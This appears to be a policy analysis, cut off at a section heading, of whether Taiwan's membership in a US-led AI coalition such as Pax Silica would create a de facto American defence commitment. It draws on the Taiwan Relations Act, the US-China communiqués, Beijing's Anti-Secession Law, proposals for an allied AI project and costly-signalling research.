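# Taiwan's Membership in an Allied AI Coalition and US Strategic Ambiguity

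## What does the United States promise Taiwan, and what does it leave open?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people across a strait from mainland China, and a major semiconductor producer. Its government, in Taipei, still uses the name Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC), whose government is in Beijing, claims Taiwan as its territory but has never governed it. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979. It still sells Taiwan arms but does not say whether it would go to war if Beijing attacked, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

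An allied AI project, meaning a joint effort by the United States and selected partners to build, supply or secure advanced AI, would depend on chips from Taiwan, so Taiwan is an obvious candidate for membership. Washington already leads one coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Would giving Taiwan formal membership in an allied AI project amount to a promise to defend the island, and how would Beijing respond? Any answer has to start from what Washington has already promised in a defunct treaty, a statute still in force, three joint statements with Beijing, and a set of assurances that American officials first gave Taiwan in private.

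### From a treaty to a statute

American policy on defending Taiwan has changed sharply before. In January 1950, President Truman indicated that he would not stand in the PRC's way if it tried to take the island. After the Korean War broke out that June, he ordered the Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack, according to *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Four years later, Washington and Taipei signed a *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1954).

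The core of the 1954 Mutual Defense Treaty between the United States and the Republic of China (ROC) was Article 5, in which each side recognised that an armed attack on the other's territories in the West Pacific would be "dangerous to its own peace and safety" and undertook to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Article 6 limited the ROC territories covered to Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and Article 7 gave the United States the right to station forces there. The treaty's purpose, according to the preamble, was to ensure that "no potential aggressor could be under the illusion that either of them stands alone".

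Even so, the treaty did not commit the United States to fight automatically. "Act" could mean many things, and the phrase about constitutional processes left the decision to the US government. Goldstein and Schriver, in *An Uncertain Relationship* (2001), a history of what replaced the treaty, suspect that many members of Congress were surprised to discover this when they reread the treaty in 1979. This matters when comparing Taiwan's present position with that of a treaty ally, because even the treaty, though a strong promise, left Washington some choice about how to keep it.

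Beijing set three conditions for diplomatic relations. The United States had to end the treaty, withdraw its forces from Taiwan and stop recognizing the ROC, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Taiwan Enabling Act* (1979), a report on the bill that became the new law. President Carter accepted all three in December 1978. Article 10 let either party leave the treaty on a year's notice, so it ended on 1 January 1980. In 1977 Beijing had added a fourth condition, an end to arms sales, but it agreed to relations without getting this. Carter's officials did not press Beijing to renounce force because they reasoned that no Chinese government would do so over what it regarded as a province.

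Carter then sent Congress a bill to maintain commercial and cultural ties with Taiwan, but it contained nothing substantial on security. Congress was already annoyed because it had told the President, in a 1978 law, to consult it before making policy changes that might affect the treaty, and he had not. Senators Edward Kennedy and Alan Cranston wanted to keep the existing security commitment unchanged, but without official relations. Carter warned that he might veto anything contrary to the new relationship with Beijing. Goldstein and Schriver describe the solution as a longer, weaker version of the language of Article 5.

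The recasting dropped a phrase that treated an attack on Taiwan as a danger to the United States itself. Senator Charles Percy tried to restore something like it with an amendment stating that such an attack would threaten American security interests. The Senate rejected the amendment on 8 March 1979 by 50 votes to 42, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. It would have passed if five senators had switched their votes. The vagueness of the final law was therefore deliberate. Some members feared entrapment, in which Taiwan would draw the United States into a war it would not have chosen. Others cared more about the new relationship with Beijing, or about Japan and South Korea, or did not want to give another president wide discretion so soon after Vietnam.

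### What the words of the Act require

The *Taiwan Relations Act* (TRA) became US law on 10 April 1979. It contains both statements of policy and instructions, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Section | Key words | What the United States must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b)(4) | Non-peaceful efforts to settle Taiwan's future are "of grave concern to the United States" | Nothing; Congress declared an attitude |
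| 2(b)(5) | "to provide Taiwan with arms of a defensive character" | Follow a policy, which section 3(a) turns into an instruction |
| 2(b)(6) | "to maintain the capacity of the United States to resist" force or coercion | Keep the means to resist, with no duty to use them |
| 3(a) | "will make available to Taiwan such defense articles and defense services" as it needs | Supply arms, in amounts that the President and Congress judge necessary |
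| 3(c) | The President must "inform the Congress promptly" of a threat, and the two "shall determine" the response | Report and decide; the content of the decision is open |
| 4(d) | The Act offers no basis for "exclusion or expulsion" of Taiwan from international organisations | Nothing, except refrain from citing the Act as grounds for keeping Taiwan out |

Section 2(b)(6) comes closest to a pledge of defence, but it only makes it US policy to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan and does not require the United States to use it. Section 3(c) does not promise defence either. It says the President and Congress shall "determine" what action is appropriate, whereas under the treaty each party would "act". The committee reports that Goldstein and Schriver quote show how little this settles. The House report called for "a prompt response" without specifying one, and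 the Senate report conceded that the outcome might be "a decision to do nothing".

The Act covers more kinds of danger than the treaty did, but promises less about each. Article 5 of the treaty covered armed attack. Section 2(b)(4) of the Act extends to "boycotts or embargoes", and section 3(c) tells the President to report threats to Taiwan's "social or economic system".

The firmest US duty to Taiwan is to supply arms. Section 3(b) of the Taiwan Relations Act requires the President and Congress to decide what Taiwan gets "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". Presidents still have some discretion. Congress rejected amendments that would have barred them from considering Beijing's views or listed specific weapons for sale, and in January 1982 the Reagan administration turned down Taiwan's request for an advanced fighter.

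Section 4(d) of the TRA bears most directly on membership of an AI project, but it concerns Taiwan's "continued membership" in international bodies, which most naturally means bodies it already belonged to. It does not direct the United States to sponsor Taiwan for anything new. The Taiwan Assurance Act of 2020, which the U.S. Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024) reprints beside the TRA, goes further. It makes it American policy to advocate Taiwan's membership in international organisations "for which statehood is not a requirement". An AI coalition without a statehood rule would seem to fit, if a loose coalition counts as an international organisation. Neither provision connects membership with defence.

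The lack of diplomatic relations also would not prevent the United States from making agreements with Taiwan. Under section 4(b)(1), American laws that refer to foreign countries apply to Taiwan as well. Section 6 routes official dealings through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation that does most of what an embassy does, and section 12 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of any agreement the Institute makes. An agreement admitting Taiwan to an AI project could presumably be made through the Institute too.

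Congress has since built extensively on the Act, with careful wording about the use of force. Like the Act, a 2021 law made it policy to maintain a "capacity", in this case to resist a "fait accompli", meaning a Chinese seizure of Taiwan before the United States could respond. In 2024 Congress authorised up to $300 million for a security cooperation programme with Taiwan and added a clause stating that the section does not authorise sending American forces into hostilities. The Formosa Resolution of 1955 did authorise the President to use force to protect Taiwan, but Congress repealed it in 1974.

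### Ambiguity is a policy

The TRA does not contain the phrase "strategic ambiguity." The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the Act, because Congress did not specify whether the United States would defend Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* attributes it mainly to presidents, who for decades have refused to say. Both are right, because Congress left the question open and presidents have chosen not to answer it. A president could announce that the United States would defend Taiwan, a position known as strategic clarity, without any change to the Act, though section 3(c) would still give Congress a part in the actual decision. A president could also announce that the United States would not defend Taiwan. Analysts disagree about whether refusing to answer still works, and President Trump's remarks in 2026 have added to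 Taiwanese doubts about American support.

Giving Taiwan a seat in the AI coalition could change what people in Beijing and Taipei expect the United States to do. It could not violate strategic ambiguity, because strategic ambiguity is not a rule.

The usual rationale for the silence is dual deterrence, which means discouraging both an attack by Beijing and a declaration of independence by Taipei. Beijing has to plan for an American response because it cannot rule one out. Taipei might have to fight alone if it declared independence, since it cannot count on American help, least of all in a crisis it started. American officials express the same aim in terms of the status quo. The State Department's formula, reproduced in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Beijing's "One China Principle" and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026), is to oppose unilateral changes "from either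 side" and not to support Taiwan's independence. The 2025 National Security Strategy states more mildly that the United States "does not support" any unilateral change (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The Taiwan Relations Act addresses coercion of Taiwan at length but has no clause against a declaration of independence. The restraint on Taipei comes from what presidents and their officials say and decline to say. A step that made American defence of Taiwan look certain would therefore strengthen deterrence of Beijing but weaken the restraint on Taipei, and nothing in the statute would make up for that loss.

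### One China, in two versions

The one-China *principle* and the one-China *policy* are often confused. The principle is Beijing's position that there is only one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC's government is its sole legal government. Under the policy, the United States recognises the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China and acknowledges, without endorsing, Beijing's claim to Taiwan. The United States takes no position on who holds sovereignty over the island.

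Chinese officials often assert that every country with diplomatic ties to Beijing has accepted its "one-China principle." The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls that false. It also found that the phrase is relatively new. The phrase appears four times, in passing, in Beijing's first white paper on Taiwan, published in 1993. It appears 41 times in the second, published in 2000, and is part of the title.

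American policy rests partly on three joint communiqués with China. In the first, from President Nixon's visit in 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. It did not challenge that view, and it set the withdrawal of American forces from the island as an ultimate objective. In the second, in December 1978, the United States recognised Beijing and established diplomatic relations with it, kept "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan, and again acknowledged "the Chinese position".

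The Chinese texts translate "acknowledge" in two different ways. The 1972 text uses *renshi*, to be aware of, while the 1978 text uses *chengren*, which is much closer to "recognise" and implies agreement. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *The One-China Policy* explains that the United States holds the English version to be binding because the two sides negotiated that version. Each government can therefore cite a text that supports its own account of what happened.

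In the third communiqué, of August 1982, the United States said it did not seek a "long-term policy of arms sales" to Taiwan, agreed not to exceed recent levels and said it intended to reduce its sales gradually. It also said it had no intention of pursuing a policy of "two Chinas", a statement that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists among Washington's commitments. If Taiwan joined an AI project on equal terms with members that were all recognised states, Beijing could cite that statement. Washington could answer with the 1978 text, which allows for commercial and other unofficial relations.

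Before publishing the 1982 communiqué, President Reagan had his envoy give Taiwan's president the Six Assurances about what the United States had not conceded. According to the original cable, which the American Institute in Taiwan has published, the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, consult Beijing on them beforehand, mediate, revise the TRA, or take a position on sovereignty. It also said it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. The cable made the promised reduction in arms sales conditional on Beijing's continuing to seek a peaceful solution.

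None of the Six Assurances concerns American forces defending Taiwan, and most do not commit the United States to any future conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares three official versions and finds that five of the six are in the past tense in the original cable. The phrase "have not agreed" describes a negotiation in 1982 without ruling out a later agreement. In the version that Secretary of State George Shultz cleared for release a month later, two of the six concern future conduct. Congress has referred to the assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without settling how far they guide future policy. A pending bill would merge the versions into one text and have Congress review certain actions, such as pausing arms sales or negotiating over them with Beijing.

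### Beijing's law on the use of force

Beijing has its own statute, the National People's Congress's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005). Article 8 sets out when the state would use "non-peaceful means". Any one of three conditions is enough: "Taiwan independence" forces bring about secession in fact, "major incidents entailing Taiwan's secession" occur, or the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The cabinet and the Central Military Commission decide, then report to the legislature's standing committee. The English translation says the state "shall" use force under these conditions. The Chinese text uses 得 (*dé*), which in legal writing normally means "may", so the original reads more like permission to use force than a requirement.

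Neither joining an international body nor forming an alliance with the United States is on the list. But the law does not define a "major incident" or say who judges when peaceful possibilities have run out, so no one can tell in advance from its text whether a given step would count. That vagueness is useful to Beijing. Lin and Lai observe in *Employing "Non-Peaceful" Means Against Taiwan*, a report on a 2024 conference in Taipei, that China has increasingly used the law to dissuade foreign governments, organisations and individuals from deepening their ties with the island.

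Article 7 is less well known but may be more relevant. It lists subjects that the two sides of the strait may negotiate, including the room for international activity that suits Taiwan's "status". Article 3 rules out interference by outside forces. Together, the two articles make Taiwan's place in international bodies a matter for Beijing and Taipei to settle, and a seat offered by Washington would bypass that negotiation.

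## What would joining an allied AI project involve, and how close is Taiwan to it?

An allied AI project could be anything from a short statement of shared principles to a jointly owned supercomputer, and membership would mean something different for Taiwan in each case. Governments have so far created something close to a statement of principles. Researchers have drawn up plans for a shared supercomputer, and two of the more detailed plans treat Taiwan in opposite ways.

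### Plans for a shared project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies build the most advanced AI together, in a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". He projected that by 2030 training a single leading model could take tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people needs. Allies could share the cost of hundreds of billions of dollars and supply things the United States lacks, above all the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Belfield names TSMC as one of nine possible corporate partners.

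Belfield uses "allies" to mean liberal democracies, and he lists Taiwan beside Japan and South Korea. Calling all three allies obscures the fact that the United States has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea but has had none with Taiwan since 1980.

His model is the F-35 fighter programme. He chose it over CERN, the European physics laboratory, because CERN's research has little military use and rival states can safely share it. The United States leads the F-35 programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and partner countries are divided into three tiers. The tiers differ in how much a country pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for subcontracts, and how early it gets aircraft.

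Tiers would be convenient for Taiwan, since Washington could admit it at a low one and promote it later. But the F-35 programme is a poor guide to what membership would mean for Taiwan's defence. Taiwan would be the first partner whose membership raised the question of whether the United States had promised to defend it. The six F-35 partners Belfield lists (Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway) already had defence treaties with the United States. Norway, for example, had been covered by NATO since 1949.

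Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies would agree on terms before joining. After that, the US government would notify or consult them, and they could leave if they were unhappy. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

In his plan, Belfield presents American protection as a reason for allies to stay loyal. He asks whether allies shut out by Washington could build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a distant second best. East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France would step in. He does not ask whether letting Taiwan in would oblige the United States to protect it.

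He also argues that an allied project would worry Beijing less than a purely American one, since no president could secretly talk a whole group of allies into a surprise attack. The argument looks weaker if one of those allies is Taiwan. Belfield says that a rival that expected to lose the race and could not get an agreement might turn to sanctions, espionage, cyberattacks, blockades or even threats of strikes, and a blockade is much easier to imagine against Taiwan than against the United States.

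Belfield pairs the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement's members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to countries that did not meet international safeguards on AI. He counts only five places that matter in the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A research partnership could in principle buy Taiwan's chips without admitting Taiwan, but a chip agreement would hardly work without the main manufacturer. Belfield suggests that joining the chip agreement might be a condition for joining the partnership, so Taiwan would probably join the chip agreement first, as a supplier.

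Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a rival plan that leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. Forethought is a research organisation, and it defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the "Five Eyes", an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four qualify because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan would pass that test more easily than any of them, but the stated reason for leaving it out is to make China more likely to join.

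China and Taiwan could both join later by buying shares. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, suggests that Taiwan invest as "Chinese Taipei", a name it already uses at the World Trade Organization. The footnote also suggests that Taiwan could perhaps get its shares at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that states set up to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat's members voted according to how much they used the system, and that an American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. In the AI project, members would vote according to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%,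 with the last 10% reserved for all countries in good standing. As a latecomer, Taiwan would get votes and a share of the profits. It would not host the project's data centres, hold any part of the finished AI model, or have access to the "kill switches" that would let the founders shut down the data centres.

Each plan's treatment of Taiwan follows from its treatment of China. Belfield rules China out because of the risk of espionage, so he loses nothing by including Taiwan. Forethought wants China to take part, so Taiwan's status becomes something to bargain with. The Forethought plan is explicitly a work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong, but anyone who wanted both governments in the project would face the same trade-off.

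Forethought does not discuss what membership would mean for Taiwan's defence either. The closest provision in its draft treaty is a promise to countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, could read that promise as a ban on using the AI to help the island resist an attack.

Both plans also allow cooperation with Taiwan's chip industry without its government. TSMC could be a corporate partner in Belfield's plan or buy non-voting shares in Forethought's. Including a company would raise far fewer questions about one China than including the government in Taipei.

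### Five depths of membership

The two plans and the existing coalition, Pax Silica, together suggest five levels of membership that differ in how closely they would bind Taiwan and the United States, though neither plan grades membership this way.

The shallowest form of membership is *signing a declaration*. Taiwan would spend no money and share no secrets. In return, it would be listed as a signatory alongside governments that mostly do not recognise it as a state.

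The next level of membership involves *joint rules on supply and technology security*, including common export controls, checks on foreign investment, and tracking of where chips go. Taiwan already does some of this. According to Belfield, the American chip controls on China depend on the cooperation of producers including Taiwan. He thinks a registry of the best AI chips could start with reports from only six companies, including TSMC, and later add inspections of factories and data centres. Membership at this level would make Taiwan's cooperation an obligation to the group and give Taiwan a say in writing the rules.

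The third depth is *shared computing and funding*, where the existing coalition is far smaller than the plans. Belfield envisions hundreds of billions of dollars. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that, as of early December 2026, Pax Silica had a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. (Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives the Panama request as $50 billion, which looks like a slip.) Taiwan has promised far more outside the coalition. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that, under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwan's companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and its government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. This money supports industry in the United States, so it gives Washington a reason to value Taiwan's companies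 without putting any American property on the island.

At a fourth depth, members would *share model weights and secrets*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield suggests that the project could either keep the weights in one place and let members use the model over a network, or send copies under tight security to licensed companies or agencies in each country. An invading army could capture a licensed copy in Taiwan, or spies could steal it beforehand.

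In Forethought's version, by contrast, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. It suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method, which hides a secret in a mathematical curve and gives each holder one point on it. With nine founders, any six points would determine the curve, while five would fit every possible secret equally well. If Taiwan were a tenth founder, unlocking would take seven of ten. Beijing would learn nothing from capturing Taiwan's share, and the other nine founders could still unlock the model. So sharing weights could leave the United States with a great deal to lose in Taiwan or almost nothing, depending on the engineering.

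Sharing staff could be harder than sharing model weights. Belfield notes that many secure government facilities require citizenship and turn away staff with close friends or family in hostile states, because a foreign government could threaten those people. A rule against such ties would probably exclude many good Taiwanese engineers, because many Taiwanese families have relatives or businesses in China.

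The deepest kind of membership would put *project sites and foreign staff in Taiwan*. Pax Silica already has a proposed site in another member country, an industrial hub in the Philippines. Bean gives its area as 40,000 acres, while Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, compares it to about 3,000 football fields, which is closer to 4,000 acres. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it. Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, reported that in July a senior US official had to answer suggestions that the hub would erode Manila's jurisdiction over its own land.

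The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, so an American-backed hub there adds to an existing promise. In Taiwan, American engineers and equipment could become a tripwire, so that an attack that hit them would draw in the United States. But neither Belfield's plan nor Forethought's would put a data centre in Taiwan. Belfield wants the main computers in the United States, because spreading them out reduces efficiency and weakens security. In one experiment he cites, a small model took about twice as long to train when the computing was distributed. Forethought would place half the computing in the other founding countries, which do not include Taiwan.

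Taiwan's chip factories are already exposed to an attack, whether or not its government joins an allied AI project. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimates that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Its analyst expects closer cooperation on AI to reinforce the "silicon shield", the idea that the factories deter an attack because all sides depend on them. The Trump administration, however, is trying to reduce American dependence on these factories. It wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, and its pressure on Taiwan to help has made people there trust it less. Only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was running when Stimson published in May 2026, so for now the United States has a large stake in Taiwan's safety even if Taiwan never joins.

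### Taiwan's year outside Pax Silica

Pax Silica has hardly gone beyond the first two depths. It began with a summit that Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, convened in Washington in December 2025. Representatives came from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. The State Department's list of participants and guests, published the day before the summit, did not include Taiwan. However, a fact sheet on the coalition's website listed Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD under "guest contributions", according to Taipei Times.

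Taiwan's omission from the group was odd. An academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea were included because they are central to advanced chip manufacturing. By that standard, Taiwan had the strongest case for inclusion.

Helberg denied that Washington had sidelined Taiwan. He said Taiwan "was at the table" and took part in the sessions on semiconductors and manufacturing. He said it had a separate status because the United States did not want to duplicate talks already under way in the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a bilateral channel started in 2020. When a reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he asked for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

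The first explanation is not very convincing. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which partners sign a common declaration and also make individual agreements with Washington. If other partners can do both, Taiwan's bilateral channel does not explain why it has not signed the declaration. Helberg's remark about sensitive conversations is a more plausible explanation, but he did not say what was sensitive or to whom.

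Those conversations led to a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration, which Taiwanese and American representatives signed on 27 January 2026 at the sixth round of the bilateral dialogue. The statement came with a roadmap for cooperation. Helberg led the American side and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, led the Taiwanese. The meeting also covered economic coercion, critical minerals and the certification of drone components. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no timeframe for Taiwan's entry, according to Taipei Times. A week later, President Lai Ching-te said the statement showed a shared commitment to strengthening economic security, as Focus Taiwan's *Lai* (2026) reported.

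Taiwan accepted the same principles as the signatories, but in a bilateral document with the United States. Japan, India and the other signatories did not have to sign alongside Taiwan, so none of them has made even a symbolic commitment to Taiwan.

Ten more partners signed at a second summit in Washington in late June, bringing the total to 24, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). Taiwan attended as a non-signatory. The State Department told a Taiwanese news agency that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing played a key part in the AI revolution, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026), but this does not explain why Taiwan had not signed. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors, and a senior American diplomat at the summit urged that such chips stay in the hands of "trusted partners", according to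 Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

The European Union signed in June although it is not a state, which weakens any argument that Taiwan's lack of recognition keeps it out. Pax Silica also seems to meet the Taiwan Assurance Act's test of not requiring statehood, so the obstacle is probably political.

Observers disagree on whether Taiwan is a member. Taiwan Sun counts 24 signatories, including the European Union, and mentions Taiwan separately as having endorsed the principles. Bean writes of 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan". This leaves room to treat Taiwan as part of the group or to cite the signature page as evidence that it isn't. That ambiguity may be useful to Washington for the same reasons as its broader strategic ambiguity over Taiwan.

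In August the State Department was preparing a letter telling 35 governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework on AI. Kazakhstan had joined both. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft of the letter, which Reuters obtained. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the text would change.

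Although the document is non-binding, "commitment" in the letter means exclusivity. The drafters wanted partners to stay out of China's framework and did not offer them protection in return. Taiwan does not face that choice, because Beijing is very unlikely to invite it into its framework as a separate member. The 35 recipients of the letter had signed a looser American statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. Taiwan Sun names eight of them, not including Taiwan.

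On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments went further, signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security and resilience. This is the beginning of the second depth, joint rules. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

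Taiwan was not one of the ten, and US officials do not appear to have explained why. Its absence may not be significant, since fourteen of the 24 signatories of the original declaration did not sign in San Francisco either, among them Germany, the Philippines and the European Union. The Netherlands was also missing, although the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Of the five places that Belfield considers essential to controlling the supply of AI chips, only three signed.

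In May 2026, the Stimson Center noted that American officials had hinted that Taiwan might sign the original declaration later. Taiwan had not signed by the start of December, almost a year after the launch, and Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December. Whether leaving Taiwan out is itself a signal is a separate question.

### The declarations beside a defence clause

The 1954 treaty between Washington and Taipei is a useful comparison for judging what the other signatories would owe Taiwan if it signed, because it shows what the United States writes when it means to promise defence.

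| Text | The danger | What the parties undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defense Treaty, Article 5 (1954) | An armed attack on either side's territories in the West Pacific | To "act to meet the common danger", each by its constitutional processes |
| Pax Silica Declaration (2025) | Unfair trade practices; "undue access, influence, or control" over technology and infrastructure | To work together on supply chains, investment and the enforcement of their own policies |
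| San Francisco Declaration (2026) | Theft of sensitive technology; disruption or hostile control of infrastructure | To safeguard both as a "shared endeavour" and enforce their own policies more strongly |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses the word "security" nine times in about a page and a half. Seven of these refer to economic, investment or supply chain security. The eighth is in the phrase "mutual security and prosperity", which trustworthy AI systems are said to help safeguard. The ninth comes closest to defence, as the signatories intend to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation". But the example given is "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market policies, which in practice means things like Chinese subsidies and dumping. The declaration does not mention armed attack, and it contains no duties that a government could clearly breach, since its verbs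 are "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend".

The San Francisco text uses warmer language, somewhat like that of an alliance treaty. Its signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". But vigilance falls well short of action. The measures they describe are stronger enforcement of national policies, more diverse supply chains and cooperation through working groups, and a government could do all of these without deploying military forces.

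The San Francisco Declaration's list of dangers includes the disruption or hostile control of ports, transport links, communications and energy networks, whether or not anyone fires a shot. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would fit that description. Like the Taiwan Relations Act, the declaration defines the danger broadly and leaves the response open. If Taiwan signed it, nine governments besides the United States would be on record that this kind of harm to a participant was their shared concern. They would not have agreed to a military response, but a Taiwanese government under blockade would certainly cite the declaration to them.

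The ten governments describe themselves as acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples", which might make it hard for Taiwan to sign. In a text about supply chains, "independence" presumably means freedom from economic pressure. But if Taiwan signed, Beijing would probably not read it that way, and Washington would have to reconcile the word with its own policy on Taiwan's independence.

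## When does a non-military tie become a security commitment?

The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea when North Korea invaded in June 1950, but it went to war within days. So the lack of a defence clause in the Pax Silica texts does not settle what membership would mean for Taiwan. A de facto security commitment is an expectation, without a treaty, that one state will fight for another, strong enough that failing to meet it would harm the first state. Many people already expect the United States to fight for Taiwan, for reasons unrelated to AI. Membership in an allied AI project would add to the commitment only if it made American intervention seem more likely or made staying out more harmful to the United States.

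Political scientists have described several ways a tie can become a security commitment, but they were writing about troops, threats and alliance treaties. Their main experiments and case studies did not test whether an economic or technological agreement makes military help more likely, so applying their results to an AI project is an extrapolation.

### Promises and payments

Deterrence, as Defense Priorities (2025) defines it, means holding force in reserve to change what an adversary expects to lose and gain by acting. But a threat to fight a nuclear power on someone else's behalf is hard to believe. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make such a threat more believable. They can *tie their hands* by creating "audience costs", the political punishment they would suffer at home for not following through. Or they can *sink costs*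 by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops.

Tying hands penalizes a leader only for backing down, which gives the leader a reason not to. A government incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, so the cost doesn't change its choice between fighting and giving way. A sunk cost works only as evidence that the government cares, because one that didn't care would not have incurred it.

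A president who said at a signing ceremony that America would always stand by Taiwan would slightly limit his own future choices, even if Taiwan had signed only a declaration of principles. But that limit would come from the speech, which he could give without admitting Taiwan to anything.

Joint rules on supply and technology security would create obligations. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, describes research dating back to Robert Keohane in 1984 on how international institutions bind states that no one can force to comply. A state that violates an institution's provisions damages its own reputation. If the provisions cover export controls and chip tracking, the United States would damage its reputation by selling chips to the wrong buyer. It could still decline to defend Taiwan against an invasion without violating them. Failing to help Taiwan could be a violation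 if the provisions included a clause on helping members through a blockade, but Pax Silica contains nothing like that.

Reiter thinks governments rarely tie their hands, even in military matters, because they fear being dragged into what he calls the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let signatories stay out, so none has been clearly violated. Fearon had advised leaders generally to prefer tying hands to sinking costs when they can, but Reiter thinks they do the opposite. The 1954 US treaty with Taipei, with its reference to "constitutional processes", fits his account well. If Washington would not let a defence treaty bind it tightly, a declaration on supply chains seems unlikely to do so.

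Shared computing and funding would create sunk costs, but these would be little evidence that the United States would defend Taiwan. A useful test is whether a government with no intention of defending Taiwan would have spent the same money. Such a government would still pay for a data centre in the United States that uses Taiwanese chips, because it wants the AI. The $250 billion that Taiwan's companies have promised to invest in American industry is a cost to Taiwan, so it is evidence of how much Taiwan wants American goodwill, not of what Washington would do in a war.

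Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's list, one of which is a cost that a state pays in instalments. This kind of signal would suit a project that takes years to fund. In Quek's experiments, instalments improved credibility when the costs were high, as did sunk costs and tied hands. But Pax Silica's proposed fund of $250 million is a small sum for the US government.

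Troops also send a stronger signal than data centres because they can improve the odds of winning a war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army uses up money whether or not war comes, and also makes fighting a better option by raising the chance of winning. An American data centre in Taiwan could cost billions of dollars without making a war any easier to win.

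### Americans in the way

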